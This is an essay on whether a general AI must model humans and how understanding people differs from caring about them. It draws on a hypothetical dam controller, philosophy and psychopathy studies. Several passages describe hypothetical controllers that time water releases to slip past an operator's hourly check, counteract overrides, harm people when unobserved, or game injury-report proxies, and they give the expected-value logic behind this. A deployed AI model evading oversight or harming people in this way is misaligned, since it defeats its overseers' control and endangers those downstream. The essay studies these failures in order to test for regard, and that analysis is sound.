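# Can a General-Purpose AI Lack Any Model of Humans, and How Does Having a Concept of People Differ from Having Regard for Them?

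## The question and its terms

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines a general-purpose AI system as one that can perform a variety of tasks instead of one specific function. The best-known such systems learned from text that people wrote, and they contain a great deal of information about people. It is less clear whether a capable system must contain such information. In principle, an AI might understand rivers, metals and prime numbers very well and represent nothing about humans. It is also unclear what else a system that does represent people would need in order to give weight to their interests apart from their usefulness to it. Both questions bear on AI safety, where the 2019 essay *Thoughts on Human Models* argued for designs that avoid modelling people.

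### Four ways to run a dam

In an invented example, an AI system controls the gates and turbines of a dam above a town. It reads the reservoir level, the weather forecast and the price of electricity, resets the gates every few minutes, and gets more power out of the river than any human crew has. Operators in a control room can override it.

Suppose that the system has no concept of people. It models the water superbly, but every so often an operator closes a gate that it has opened, perhaps because of a canoe race. The system treats the closure as one more disturbance, like driftwood jamming the gate. Some real learning methods work this way. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) describes basic approaches that ignore other agents and treat the changes they cause as random fluctuation. When the other agents change their habits,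 the environment appears to change its rules. *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (2021) links this to slow adaptation and difficulty in settling on a good strategy. If the operators grew more cautious after a flood scare, the pattern of closures would change and the system would have to relearn it. The system might also learn to open the gates wider beforehand to make up for the closures, and so work against the operators without representing that they exist.

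If the system has a concept of people but no regard for them, it predicts that the night operator will check the downstream gauge on the hour and close the gates if the water has passed a certain mark. So it releases the most water at five past. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Respect* (2003) calls this sort of attention "obstacle respect". A climber has it for the weather and a tennis player for her opponent's backhand, because either could defeat a plan that didn't allow for it. Such a system can look considerate. If releases without warning led to complaints, and complaints led to overrides, it would sound a siren before every release, but only as long as the siren helped it avoid overrides.

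Engineers can also protect the town without giving the system any concept of people. They program the control software never to let more than 400 cubic metres of water a second through the gates, because the streets stay dry below that figure. We say that such a system "respects" the limit, though no attitude lies behind its behaviour, just as we say that a virus does not respect borders. This protection may well be more dependable than good intentions, but it covers only what the engineers thought of. If the town later opens a campsite on lower ground, the software will still allow 400 cubic metres a second, which is enough to flood the tents.

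A system with both a concept of people and regard for them would treat the campsite as a reason to act differently. It would represent that people sleep there in August, predict what the water would do to them, and hold back the release, even though the release is within the limit, nobody in the control room is watching, and electricity prices are at their highest.

On an ordinary day in March, all of these systems might release the same amount of water. Their differences show up in the cases of the campsite and the inattentive operator, so tests for regard have to look beyond everyday conduct.

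### How a language model is made

Which of these a real system resembles depends in part on how its developers trained it. A language model is a neural network, a very large set of simple processing units arranged in connected layers. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections, called "weights", which start at random values. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, developers feed the network huge amounts of text, and it learns to predict each next word or piece of a word from what came before. When a prediction is wrong, the training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the right continuation more likely. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this involves billions or trillions of examples, weeks or months of computing, and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is called a base model, and it is generally not yet fit for practical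 use, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

Post-training covers the later stages that shape the base model's behaviour. Developers may train it further on examples of the answers they want. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries something, receives a score, and has its weights adjusted to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score can come from people, who mark which of two answers they prefer, or from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs or a sum comes out right. Human feedback rewards a model for producing what people approve of, so a model that can anticipate approval has an advantage, whereas checking a sum need not involve anyone's opinion.

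Engineers could therefore build the dam's controller in very different ways. They could train it with reinforcement learning alone, in a simulator that contains water, gates and an electricity price, with a reward for every megawatt-hour. That training would include no explicit information about people. Or they could connect the gates to a language model, whose pretraining text would have included novels, accident reports and complaints to the water board. Whether "an AI" could lack a model of humans depends on which of these kinds of system it is.

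### Representation, concept, world model

Many things carry information about people without being a model of them. When a town cooks dinner, demand for electricity rises, the turbine at the dam works harder, and its bearing gets hotter. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three senses in which researchers speak of representation. In the loosest sense, any internal state that depends statistically on something represents it, so a controller that logs the bearing's temperature represents the town's cooking. A stricter sense requires the information to be relevant to the system's goals, in a format that other parts of the system could use, or both. The strictest sense requires that the system actually use the information.

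For the question about people, a representation is best defined as a pattern inside a system that carries information about something and that the system can use. A human-free system has no usable representation of people, whatever else it represents. If correlation were enough, no controller near a town could be human-free. If only information in active use counted, a system would be human-free whenever its current task didn't require what it had stored about people, even though a later task might. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rat in a maze, where the texture of the walls is irrelevant while the rat looks for food but becomes useful when it looks for a place to climb out. The dam system could likewise hold information about campers that it doesn't use until a new reward makes it useful.

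A concept is a reusable representation of a kind of thing that supports recognition, prediction and inference about it. Shea (2024), in *Concepts*, ties the word to deliberate conscious thought, which we shouldn't assume a machine has. But his account of what concepts do still applies. In that account, concepts sort things into categories, apply stored knowledge to new cases, and recombine, so that someone who can think that Anji loves Bryce can also think that Bryce loves Anji. A detector that fires at warm upright shapes on the spillway camera doesn't do all of this. It becomes part of a concept of people if the system uses the same representation to process the words "two anglers" in a log and to infer from a parked car that somebody may be near the water.

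A world model is an internal model that predicts what will happen next, given the present state and an action. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, builds on the standard formula $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, which gives the probability of each possible next state when the current state is $s_t$ and the system takes action $a_t$. At the dam, $s_t$ might hold the reservoir level, the inflow and the gate positions, and $a_t$ a new gate setting. The formula doesn't require the state to include people. Zhu stresses that a world model need not capture every aspect of its environment, and calls a compressed representation "control sufficient" if an agent using it can perform as well as one with the full history. A representation could be control sufficient and omit the campers entirely, provided that flooding them made no difference to the reward. Omitting the operators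 is harder, because their overrides reduce the power generated.

The term is also used for what a network has inside it, regardless of how it acts. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, say that a network contains a world model when some simple function of its internal activity recovers a feature of the world that produced the data. They call the model "learned" only if no equally simple function recovers the same feature from the raw input. Their example is a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 only to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. It came to contain a small model of the writer's state of mind: the activity of a single neuron tracked the writer's sentiment as well as the best purpose-built methods of the day. A later study questioned how much that neuron contributed to the predictions, so the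 example also shows how a network can contain information that it makes little use of.

### How much of a human model?

A human model is whatever a system represents about people, and it can be more or less detailed. The simplest is only a category for people, which lets the system tell a person from a heron on the spillway camera.

Predicting behaviour is further up, and a system can do it with or without any account of minds. *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019), a paper on human-robot interaction, compared ways for a simulated self-driving car to predict a human driver. Trucks blocked the centre and right lanes ahead, so to do well the car had to merge left in front of the driver and get them to make room. One version of the car fitted a neural network to records of what the driver did, as it might for any moving object. Another assumed that the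 driver was maximising a reward, $r_H = \theta^{T}\phi$, and had to work out only $\theta$. Here $\phi$ lists features such as distance to the other car, position in the lane and forward progress, and $\theta$ holds the weight the driver puts on each.

The car that attributed aims to the driver needed the least data. The black-box version failed to improve, even with a lot of data, unless the researchers supplied examples drawn from the best possible manoeuvre. The "driver" in that comparison was a program that matched the theory exactly, which gave the theory an advantage. When the researchers removed that match, attributing aims still worked surprisingly well, but partly because its wrong predictions happened to suit the car's short planning horizon. So a system can have some success treating people as moving objects, but it may need less data if it treats them as agents.

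Attributing aims is one piece of theory of mind, the ability to predict what others do by attributing beliefs, wants and feelings to them. Wellman (2024) reports in *Theory of Mind* that preschool children in North America and Europe typically come to understand, in this order, that people can want different things, believe different things, be ignorant, believe something false, and hide what they feel. In China, Japan and Singapore, children understand ignorance before differing beliefs. Apes and monkeys understand what others want and know, but it remains doubtful whether they understand false belief. At the dam, predicting what the operator will do requires understanding false belief when a gauge sticks and the operator thinks the river is low.

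A system may also model particular individuals. *Mind Modeling* (2026) proposes systems that keep explicit, revisable hypotheses about one user's beliefs, goals and emotions, where the same behaviour may support several hypotheses at once. For example, the night operator who closes the gates early may be cautious by temperament or may have misread the gauge. Finally, a system may model what people value, such as how bad a flooded tent is for the family in it compared with an hour of lost power. Predicting what people will approve of is not quite the same, since they can approve of a plan they would reject if they understood it.

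"It has no model of humans" makes a different claim at each of these degrees.

| What the claim denies | What the dam system could still do | What it could not do |
|---|---|---|
| Any usable representation of people | Predict water and power; treat overrides as noise | Tell a person from driftwood |
| Prediction of behaviour | Recognise a person on camera | Foresee an override |
| Theory of mind | Learn that overrides follow high gauge readings | Infer that an operator with a stuck gauge thinks the river is low |
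| Models of individuals | Predict what a typical operator believes and wants | Tell the cautious operator from the careless one |
| A model of what people value | Predict the night operator's next move | Estimate how much a flood would matter to the campers |

The degrees do not form a strict sequence. A system might have a rough picture of what townspeople generally care about but know no individual, or know one operator's habits in detail but attribute no beliefs to her. Evidence about one degree therefore reveals little about the others. A program that fails a false-belief test may still have a serviceable concept of people. Design documents also cannot settle whether a system has a model of humans. Swamy and colleagues also tested a car that had no driver model in its design and learned to act by trial and error, but the lack of a labelled component is weak evidence about what training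 has produced. Li and colleagues cite navigation agents that developed something like internal maps although their designers had given them no explicit world model.

### Regard, and why the questions belong together

Regard means giving people's interests weight for their own sake when choosing what to do. Instrumental consideration means considering people only because they help or hinder some other goal. Philosophers make the same distinction between desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* gives the example of someone who wants an espresso, believes the best one is on Main Street, and so comes to want to go to Main Street. That desire is instrumental, and chains of instrumental desires have to end in ultimate desires. On the standard account, altruism requires an ultimate desire for another person's well-being or, in the words of the Stanford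 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism*, a desire to benefit someone "for that person's sake". The distinction can apply to a dam controller without assuming that it has feelings. The test is whether the campers' safety would still affect its choices if their safety did nothing for power output. A system that fails this test need not be selfish or hostile, because some ultimate aims, such as preserving great art, are neither self-interested nor altruistic, and maximising megawatt-hours can be another.

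A system with no concept of people cannot have regard for people as such. To give the campers' interests weight for their own sake, it has to pick the campers out and represent, at least roughly, that water can hurt them. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, respect similarly involves attention to its object and contrasts with being oblivious to it. A system with no separate concept of human beings might still give weight to anything that can suffer, including the campers and the cattle on the bank, but it would need some representation that applied to the campers. The flow limit protects the campers without any such representation, so it does not involve regard for them.

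But a system can have a concept of people without having regard for them. The system that releases water at five past the hour has an excellent model of the night operator, and a more detailed model would only improve its timing. Whether learning about people tends to produce regard for them in practice is disputed and is a question for experiment. Because regard depends on having the concept, designers face a tradeoff. A system with no concept of people lacks the means to outwit its operators, which is much of the appeal of a human-free design, but it also has no chance of holding the water back for a campsite that no engineer thought to protect.

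## What separates having a concept of people from having regard for them

The dam system that releases water at five past the hour could, it seems, learn everything about the campers below, including how they would drown, and still release the water. Some philosophers think that anyone who fully understood such facts would be motivated by them, while others think that understanding motivates only when combined with a desire. If the second group is right, developers could improve a system's model of people indefinitely without giving it any reason to spare them.

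### Beliefs, desires and the amoralist

David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that reason alone never makes anyone act. A gatekeeper can work out that opening a floodgate would flood the tents in the lower field, but he will keep it shut only if he also wants something, such as the campers' safety or his own job. On this Humean view, every action needs a belief about how things are and a desire for how they should be.

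Elizabeth Anscombe's 1957 book *Intention* contains the best-known illustration of the difference. A man goes round town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may end up identical, but if they say butter and the basket holds margarine, the shopper has to change what is in the basket, while the detective has to change his list. Later philosophers called this a difference in "direction of fit". Beliefs should fit the world, while desires are satisfied when the world comes to fit them.

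Michael Smith, in a 1987 paper and his 1994 book *The Moral Problem*, restated this in terms of what the two states do. A belief that something is so tends to disappear when the person perceives that it isn't, while a desire that it be so tends to persist and disposes the person to bring it about. Smith argued that being motivated means having a goal, and that having a goal means having a desire, so a belief can't motivate by itself. An ordinary dam controller has both kinds of state. It revises its estimate of the reservoir level when a gauge reading differs, but it keeps its target level fixed and moves the gates until the water matches.

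A critic can reply that a single mental state, such as the thought "those people are in danger", might both represent the danger and dispose the thinker to rescue them. Smith answered that in real life a person can have the belief without the disposition. Somebody in a deep depression may still believe everything they used to believe about what would help their friends, but no longer have any inclination to do it.

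David Brink made a similar point about morality in his 1989 book *Moral Realism and the Foundations of Ethics*. He described an amoralist, who judges that an act is wrong, means by "wrong" what everyone else means, and doesn't care. Brink thought that we can plainly conceive of such a person, and that anyone who holds that moral judgement guarantees motivation can't take seriously a person who asks why they should be moral. The usual reply is that the amoralist uses "wrong" only to mean "what other people call wrong". But an amoralist might think that other people are mistaken about what is wrong, work out the correct answer, and still not care.

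Although Smith was a Humean about motivation, he disagreed with Brink here. He compared the amoralist to a person blind from birth who has learned to apply colour words reliably with the help of a machine. That person's correct use of the word "red" doesn't settle whether they have the concept of red. Smith held that someone who judges an act right will be motivated to do it unless they are practically irrational, for example through weakness of will or depression.

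### Does seeing the situation rightly already move you?

John McDowell rejected the Humean division itself. In two papers of the late 1970s, "Are Moral Requirements Hypothetical Imperatives?" and "Virtue and Reason", he argued that a kind person's way of seeing a situation can fully explain why they act. He allowed that we may say afterwards that they wanted to help, but denied that this desire was a separate ingredient added to a neutral view of the facts. He noted that when people urge someone to be considerate, they say things like "you don't know what it means that someone is shy and sensitive", and try to get the other person to see it. On this view, someone who agrees with every statement about a shy guest but keeps teasing them has missed something about the guest.

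McDowell also thought that, for a virtuous person, a moral requirement silences competing considerations instead of outweighing them. With a child in the spillway, such a person would see the price of electricity as no reason at all to open the gate.

The hard case for McDowell is a person who seems to see exactly what the kind person sees but does nothing. He replied that desire clouds this person's appreciation of the situation, so they do not quite share the kind person's view. A Humean will suspect that this makes the thesis true by definition, since any failure to be moved counts as a failure to see. McDowell could answer that the Humean has assumed just as much by treating "the facts" as whatever an indifferent observer can record. I know of no experiment that would settle this, because the two sides can agree on everything the unmoved person says and does.

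Brink and Smith were arguing about moral judgement, and judging that an act is wrong takes more than having a concept of a person. If Brink is right, someone can make that judgement without being motivated by it, so merely having the concept need not motivate them either. If Smith is right, the judgement does motivate a rational agent, but a system could predict people without ever making a moral judgement. McDowell comes closest to denying that the concept and the regard are separable, because he treats motivation as part of perceiving the situation. Yet even he allows that an indifferent person may know which sentences are true, and that knowledge could be enough to predict when the night operator checks the gauge. So his view doesn't guarantee that a system that predicts people well will treat them well.

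### What regard adds

P. F. Strawson's 1962 lecture "Freedom and Resentment" describes two attitudes we can take toward someone we understand perfectly well. If a man treads on my hand by accident, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but I resent him only for the contempt. Resentment, gratitude and forgiveness belong to what Strawson calls the participant attitude, in which we treat people as parties to a relationship who owe us some goodwill. In the objective attitude, we treat them as something to manage, cure or train. The dam system takes an extreme form of the objective attitude toward its night operator.

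A nurse who restrains a delirious patient is also managing him, but she may do it entirely for his sake. Strawson allowed that the objective attitude can include pity and even some kinds of love. So regard doesn't require the participant attitude. A system might protect the campers and give great weight to their interests, but none to their opinions about where to camp.

Stephen Darwall's 1977 paper "Two Kinds of Respect" describes more exactly what regard adds to a concept of people. Appraisal respect is a high opinion of someone's qualities. Recognition respect means giving proper weight, when deciding what to do, to the fact that someone is a person, and being willing to restrain oneself accordingly. We can owe recognition respect even to people we think badly of. A system could have the highest opinion of its operators' skill and use that opinion only to plan around them. It would lack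 recognition respect because it would consider them only as obstacles or tools when deciding what to do.

Harry Frankfurt's 1982 essay "The Importance of What We Care About" adds the requirement that caring persist. A desire can last for a moment, but people who care about something stay invested in it, so they stand to lose when it suffers and gain when it thrives. Frankfurt had in mind beings who identify with what they care about. A dam controller needn't do that, but the requirement still applies to it. If a system spared the campers on Monday because of the wording of a message from the control room, and ignored them on Tuesday when the wording changed, it would be odd to say that it cared about them.

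### Predictions and utilities

The difference can be put in symbols. Let $s$ be the state of the river and the machinery, and let $h$ be the state of the people: where they are, what they believe, whether they are hurt. A system with a good human model can estimate $P(s', h' \mid s, h, a)$, which is the world-model formula with people added. Without regard, it chooses the action with the highest value of

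$$\sum_{s',\,h'} P(s', h' \mid s, h, a)\, U(s').$$

People strongly affect this sum, since an alert operator changes what happens to the gates. But the utility $U$ depends only on $s'$, so two futures that differ only in whether a camper drowns get the same score. For a system with regard for people, the utility is $U(s') + w\,V(h')$, where $V$ measures how well people fare and $w$ is a positive weight. The prediction term is the same for both systems, and improving it does not change $w$. A cruel system would have a negative $w$ and would need the concept of people just as much as a kind one.

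These formulas are Humean, because they put what the agent knows in $P$ and what motivates it in the utility. Engineers can build agents this way, so some machines separate knowledge from motivation by design, whether or not virtuous people do. A trained neural network may not separate the two so neatly.

Suppose the dam system gains 10 units from a release that is certain to injure someone downstream. If the operators catch it, they shut the turbines down, and the system loses 100 units. Let $p$ be the chance of being caught. For a system without regard, the release is worth $10 - 100p$, so it refrains only if $p$ exceeds 0.1. If the system also counts the injury as a loss of 50 units, the release is worth $10 - 50 - 100p$, which is negative for every $p$.

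| Chance of being caught | Value of the release without regard | With a weight of 4 on the injury | With a weight of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 | −40 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 1 | −45 |
| 0.1 | 0 | −4 | −50 |
| 0.5 | −40 | −44 | −90 |

In the middle case, a system has some regard for people, but too little. It refrains once $p$ passes 0.06 instead of 0.1, and it will still injure someone for 10 units if nobody is looking. Even a large weight does not rule out harm. If the release had only a 10% chance of injuring anyone, a weight of 50 would subtract 5 units, and an unobserved system would go ahead. A system can therefore have regard for people and still sometimes hurt them, just as people accept similar risks when they build roads.

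### How to test for it

Setting $p$ to zero and seeing whether the system still refrains tests for regard only if the system believes that $p$ is zero, which can be hard to arrange. A system without regard that overestimates its chance of being caught by 0.5 will value the release at $10 - 100(p + 0.5)$, the same value that a weight of 50 produces, so the two systems will behave the same way. Changing the penalty can separate them. If the operators announce that they will no longer shut the turbines down, and the system believes them, the system without regard will open the gate, while one with a weight of 50 will keep it closed.

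Regard also means that the system will give up some gain for people's sake. Raising the gain from the release shows how much it will give up. A system whose regard has a weight of 50 will forgo an unobserved release worth 40 units but go ahead with one worth 60. If a system is considerate only when it has nothing to lose, its behavior is weak evidence of regard.

But software with a fixed flow limit would pass both of these tests and still flood the new campsite. A system with regard for people has to follow their interests even when the usual signs of those interests stop being reliable. This also applies to signs that a system has learned to use as a proxy. Suppose that developers trained the system by deducting 50 units for every injury report. It would behave well in most conditions. But if the phone mast at the campsite failed, a system that cared only about reports could flood the campsite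 with less risk of a deduction. A system that cared about the campers would be more cautious because they couldn't call for help.

### Evidence from psychopathy

Psychopathy is the nearest thing to a test, in humans, of whether someone can have a concept of people without having regard for them. The AI researcher Steven Byrnes has compared some kinds of AI agent with sociopaths. Psychopathy covers callousness, manipulation, shallow emotion, and impulsive and often criminal behaviour. Most of the studies below measured it with the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised. Trained assessors score its 20 items from 0 to 2, and the usual cut-off is 30 out of 40. If people with high scores understand others normally and harm them anyway, then humans too can have the concept without the regard.

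*Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, the title of a 2010 paper by Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, states the strong version of this claim. The study compared 14 psychopathic offenders and 23 other offenders at a Dutch forensic psychiatric centre with 35 healthy men, using a lower cut-off score of 26 for psychopathy. Everyone read 21 dilemmas in which harming one person brings some benefit, usually to others, and answered yes or no to "Would you X?" Seven were impersonal, like flipping a switch to divert a trolley, and 14 were personal, like pushing a man off a footbridge. All three groups said yes more often to the impersonal harms, and their answers did not differ significantly. Yet in a separate stress test, only the psychopathic men showed no significant rise in the stress hormone cortisol.

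The study gives weaker support than its title suggests. With 14 men in the key group, it could easily have missed a real difference. On four of the 11 dilemmas where the harm would help others, the psychopathic group endorsed the harm 20 to 40 percentage points more often, but answers varied too much to tell whether this was chance. The question "Would you?" is also about conduct rather than right and wrong, and *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* reports that people can answer those two kinds of question differently. The dilemmas did not measure caring, so the "don't care" half of the conclusion comes from the men's histories and emotional profiles.

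Another task tests whether people can tell moral wrongs from breaches of convention. Hitting a waiter is wrong whatever the restaurant's rules are, but wearing pyjamas to dinner is wrong only by custom. In earlier work, psychopathic adults tended to rate both kinds of act as equally forbidden. But prisoners who want to look reformed have a motive to condemn everything, so Aharoni and colleagues (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, had 109 prisoners sort the acts into the two categories. The prisoners' total psychopathy scores did not predict how accurately they sorted the acts.

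Levy (2014), in *Psychopaths and blame*, objected that the new format made the task easier, because the prisoners knew that exactly half of the acts belonged in each category. Intelligence explained 54% of the variance in their responses, which could mean that clever prisoners worked out how other people use the words. The emotional part of the psychopathy checklist predicted worse performance. If Levy is right, some of these men resemble Smith's blind user of colour words, in that they sort the acts correctly by tracking what others call moral but falter when they have to rely on their own moral sense.

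The meta-analysis *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016; in print 2018) found a weak but real relation between psychopathy and abnormal moral judgement. This fits poorly with the idea that psychopathic people do harm because they can't tell what is wrong. But the results depend on which questions people are asked. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that people can answer the standard dilemmas from learned abstract principles. In that study, psychopathic traits did affect how community volunteers answered questions about causing emotional distress.

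Other work separates what people know from what they endorse. *Disparities in the moral intuitions of criminal offenders* (Aharoni, Antonenko and Kiehl, 2011) found that among 222 male offenders, higher psychopathy was associated with weaker support for preventing harm and for fairness, but not for authority, loyalty or purity. The review *Beyond Trolleyology* describes an experiment that asked some American online workers whether they personally found an act acceptable and others whether society would. If psychopathy affected only people's own standards, it should have been associated only with the first group's answers. The review concludes that differences in personal standards and in knowledge of society's standards both played a part.

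Moral judgement is an indirect measure of what people understand about others. Callous people can do well on direct tests of mind-reading. Dolan (2025), in *Researchers studied psychopathy and mind reading ability*, reports that adults who scored higher on psychopathic "meanness" (callousness and lack of empathy) were better at interpreting social situations. This is what one would expect if having regard for people is separate from understanding them.

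### Able to, but not unprompted

Brain-imaging studies complicate this picture. In 2013, Meffert and colleagues showed 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 other men video clips of hands interacting, some of them painfully. When the men simply watched, brain regions that respond to experiencing such contact firsthand were less active in the offenders. When the researchers told everyone to feel with the people in the clips, most of the difference disappeared. Shane and Groat (2018), in *Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy*, found something similar when they showed unpleasant pictures to 67 people on probation or parole. The 15 with high psychopathy scores reacted less than the others when they just looked, but activity in their emotion-related brain regions rose when they tried to increase their response. Shane and Groat concluded that others had mistaken psychopathic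 people's lack of response in earlier studies for an inability to respond.

Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, got a less hopeful result from 121 prisoners. The prisoners looked at pictures of hands and feet in painful situations, such as a finger caught in a door, and imagined the injury happening to themselves or to someone else. The 37 with high psychopathy scores responded typically when they imagined their own pain. When they imagined another person's, their brain responses were abnormal, and the more callous their traits, the weaker the response in two regions involved in emotion. The results may conflict with Meffert's because the instructions differed. Meffert asked people to feel with the person on the screen, whereas Decety asked them to imagine that the injury was someone else's, which leaves open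 whether to feel anything about it. Shane and Groat also caution that highly psychopathic participants in the empathy experiments may have been thinking harder about the other person's pain without feeling more.

Drayton, Santos and Baskin-Sommers (2018), in *Psychopaths fail to automatically take the perspective of others*, looked for the same gap using a task that didn't involve pain. In the standard task, participants see a figure facing one wall of a room with dots on the walls, and count the dots that either they or the figure can see. Most people count their own dots more slowly and less accurately when the figure sees a different number, as if they couldn't help taking its point of view. Drayton and colleagues gave a version of this task to prisoners in Connecticut. Those with high psychopathy scores did as well as the rest when asked to take the figure's perspective, but its view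 did not interfere when they counted from their own. Prisoners who showed less interference also had more assault charges. In Neuroscience News' *Psychopaths’ Disregard for Others is Not Automatic*, Baskin-Sommers interprets the results to mean that psychopathic people seem to consider others' thoughts only when they have a specific goal that calls for it.

Researchers dispute whether the dot task measures mind-reading. *Does altercentric interference rely on mentalizing?* describes one experiment in which an arrow or a two-coloured block also produced interference, though less than a human figure did. *Beyond avatars and arrows* found interference with an invented object that had none of the features of an agent. *Visual perspective taking is not automatic in a simplified Dot task* found no automatic effect in a simpler version of the task. So the prisoners may have been less distracted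 by a directional cue rather than less attentive to a mind. The link with assault charges is some reason to think the task measures something social, but it is a correlation.

If the finding holds, it affects how to read all the others. Success on a test in which people are told to take someone's perspective shows only that they can, and they may not do so while deciding whether to hit him. Similarly, a dam system might answer perfectly when an engineer asks what 400 cubic metres a second would do to the tents, yet never use that knowledge when it sets the gates. Part of the remedy would then be to make the system use it. That would not be enough by itself, because a con man thinks about his victim's point of view constantly and without prompting. Psychopathy therefore supports the separation of concept from regard, though less cleanly than the phrase "knowing and not caring" implies. People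 with psychopathy may differ from others in how much they care, in how readily they think of anyone else, and perhaps slightly in what they understand.

### Regard with a poor concept

The converse case is a system that means well but understands little. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Conitzer imagines a series of memoirs by humans who serve ants. In the first, the humans build bridges for the colonies and spear anteaters, and the narrator ranks killing an anteater far above his own safety. Such devotion would pass any test of willingness to sacrifice. But the humans have never developed a theory of infection, so when a disease strikes, they go on with their usual tasks while the colonies collapse.

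In the second memoir, the humans can act more inventively, and they are driven by the satisfaction of killing anteaters. They cover the land with anteater farms and release the animals next to the ant colonies so that they can spear them at the last moment. The narrator is sincerely sad about the ants that get eaten. Conitzer remarks that, by the ants' own standards, this would be worse than having no humans at all. The humans' concern is tied to something that used to go along with the ants' safety, as the dam system's objective was tied to injury reports.

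Conitzer's own point is that the ants' concepts limit what they can ask for. They can ask for bridges and defence, but not for an antifungal drug, because they have no idea what one is. In later memoirs the humans understand the fungus perfectly, but the colonies still die because the humans may take only actions that ants could recognise. In the last memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they understood physics, and it is unclear whether the question has an answer. A helper with plenty of goodwill and a superb model of ants might still not know what it means to serve them. Conitzer also says explicitly that, for his purposes, it doesn't matter whether the humans are unhappy about the dying ants as long as they act the same way. He writes about what such service would achieve and leaves open how much of it is regard.

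Regard still gives a system a reason to improve a poor concept. Suppose the dam system is unobserved and assigns a 10% chance to someone being in the channel, and that a release would certainly injure anyone there. If it puts a weight of 50 on an injury, releasing without checking has an expected value of $10 - 0.1 \times 50 = 5$ units. Checking first and releasing only when the channel is empty has an expected value of $0.9 \times 10 = 9$, so the system should give up as much as 4 units of power to check. If it put no weight on the injury, it would release the water whatever the check showed, so it would have no reason to give up any power for it.

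## Formal results on whether a general agent must model people

A dam system that gives up power generation to check the channel already represents that somebody might be in it. Would competence alone produce that representation, or could a system run the dam well for decades without it? In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a "good regulator theorem", with the slogan that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that the proof shows only, under strong assumptions, that a good regulator responds to each situation in one fixed way. A controller that did the same thing whatever the river did could qualify. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued against the view in the slogan. He said that the world is its own best model, so an intelligent machine could react to what it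 senses without an internal one.

### A theorem about general agents

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals in an environment must contain a predictive model of that environment. The proof requires a description of the environment, a family of goals and a standard of competence.

The environment has a finite number of states and at least two possible actions. Taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ with a fixed probability $P_{ss'}(a)$. The agent observes the full state and can reach any state from any other. Let the state at the dam also record whether an operator has just overridden the controls.

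The simplest goals are to bring about some state now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals consist of $n$ of these, which the agent must meet in order. Goals can also include alternatives. In the paper's example, a maintenance robot succeeds if it either repairs a machine through a fixed series of steps or finds an engineer and raises the alarm.

An agent is competent if its failure rate relative to the best possible agent is at most $\delta$ on every goal of up to $n$ steps. For example, if the best possible agent would reach a goal 80% of the time, an agent with $\delta = 0.1$ must reach it at least 72% of the time. The theorem assumes nothing about how developers built or trained the agent.

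Suppose an engineer wants to find out what the dam system has learned about overrides. She gives it the goal of returning to a certain state and opening the gate 100 times, finishing with either at most $r$ overrides or more than $r$. The system has to commit to one of these two outcomes with its first action. To succeed as often as possible, it should commit to the likelier one.

When $r$ is small, "more than $r$" is the better bet, and when $r$ is large, "at most $r$" is. The best possible agent switches when $r$ reaches the median number of overrides, which is close to $100P$. If the system switches at 30, the engineer can infer that $P$ is about 0.3. An imperfect agent may switch somewhat early or late. But if it chose the wrong branch when the other was far likelier, its failure rate would exceed $\delta$. By repeating this for every state, action and outcome, the engineer can reconstruct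 the whole table of probabilities from the system's choices alone. The estimate $\hat P$ that she reads off satisfies

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The possible error shrinks as goals get longer and as the agent gets more reliable, and longer goals can make up for a great deal of unreliability. For example, an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 that handles goals of 1,001 steps must still contain an estimate of any probability of 0.5 that is accurate to within about 0.07.

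### What the dam system would have to know

Suppose the system has a failure rate of 0.1 on goals of up to 101 steps. If a certain gate setting has an even chance of keeping the reservoir below its mark, the largest possible error is $\sqrt{0.5/90}$, or about 0.075. If operators override one gate opening in a thousand, the largest possible error is about 0.005, five times the probability of an override.

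| Event, with a failure rate of 0.1 | $P$ | Steps in the goal, $n$ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reservoir stays below its mark | 0.5 | 101 | 0.075 |
| Override after an ordinary opening | 0.001 | 101 | 0.005 |
| Override after an ordinary opening | 0.001 | 10,001 | 0.0005 |
| Override after an ordinary opening | 0.001 | 222,001 | 0.0001 |
| Override just before the hourly check | 0.9 | 101 | 0.045 |

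The either-or goal shows why an agent can choose well without modeling a rare override. In 100 openings, there is a 90% chance of no override, so "at most $r$" is the better choice even when $r$ is zero. A system that treated overrides as impossible would make the same choices. Over 10,000 openings, operators would step in about ten times, and a system that ignored them would start to choose wrongly. But to get the error down to 0.0001, a tenth of the override's probability, the goals must run to about 222,000 steps, which would take more than two years at five minutes a step.

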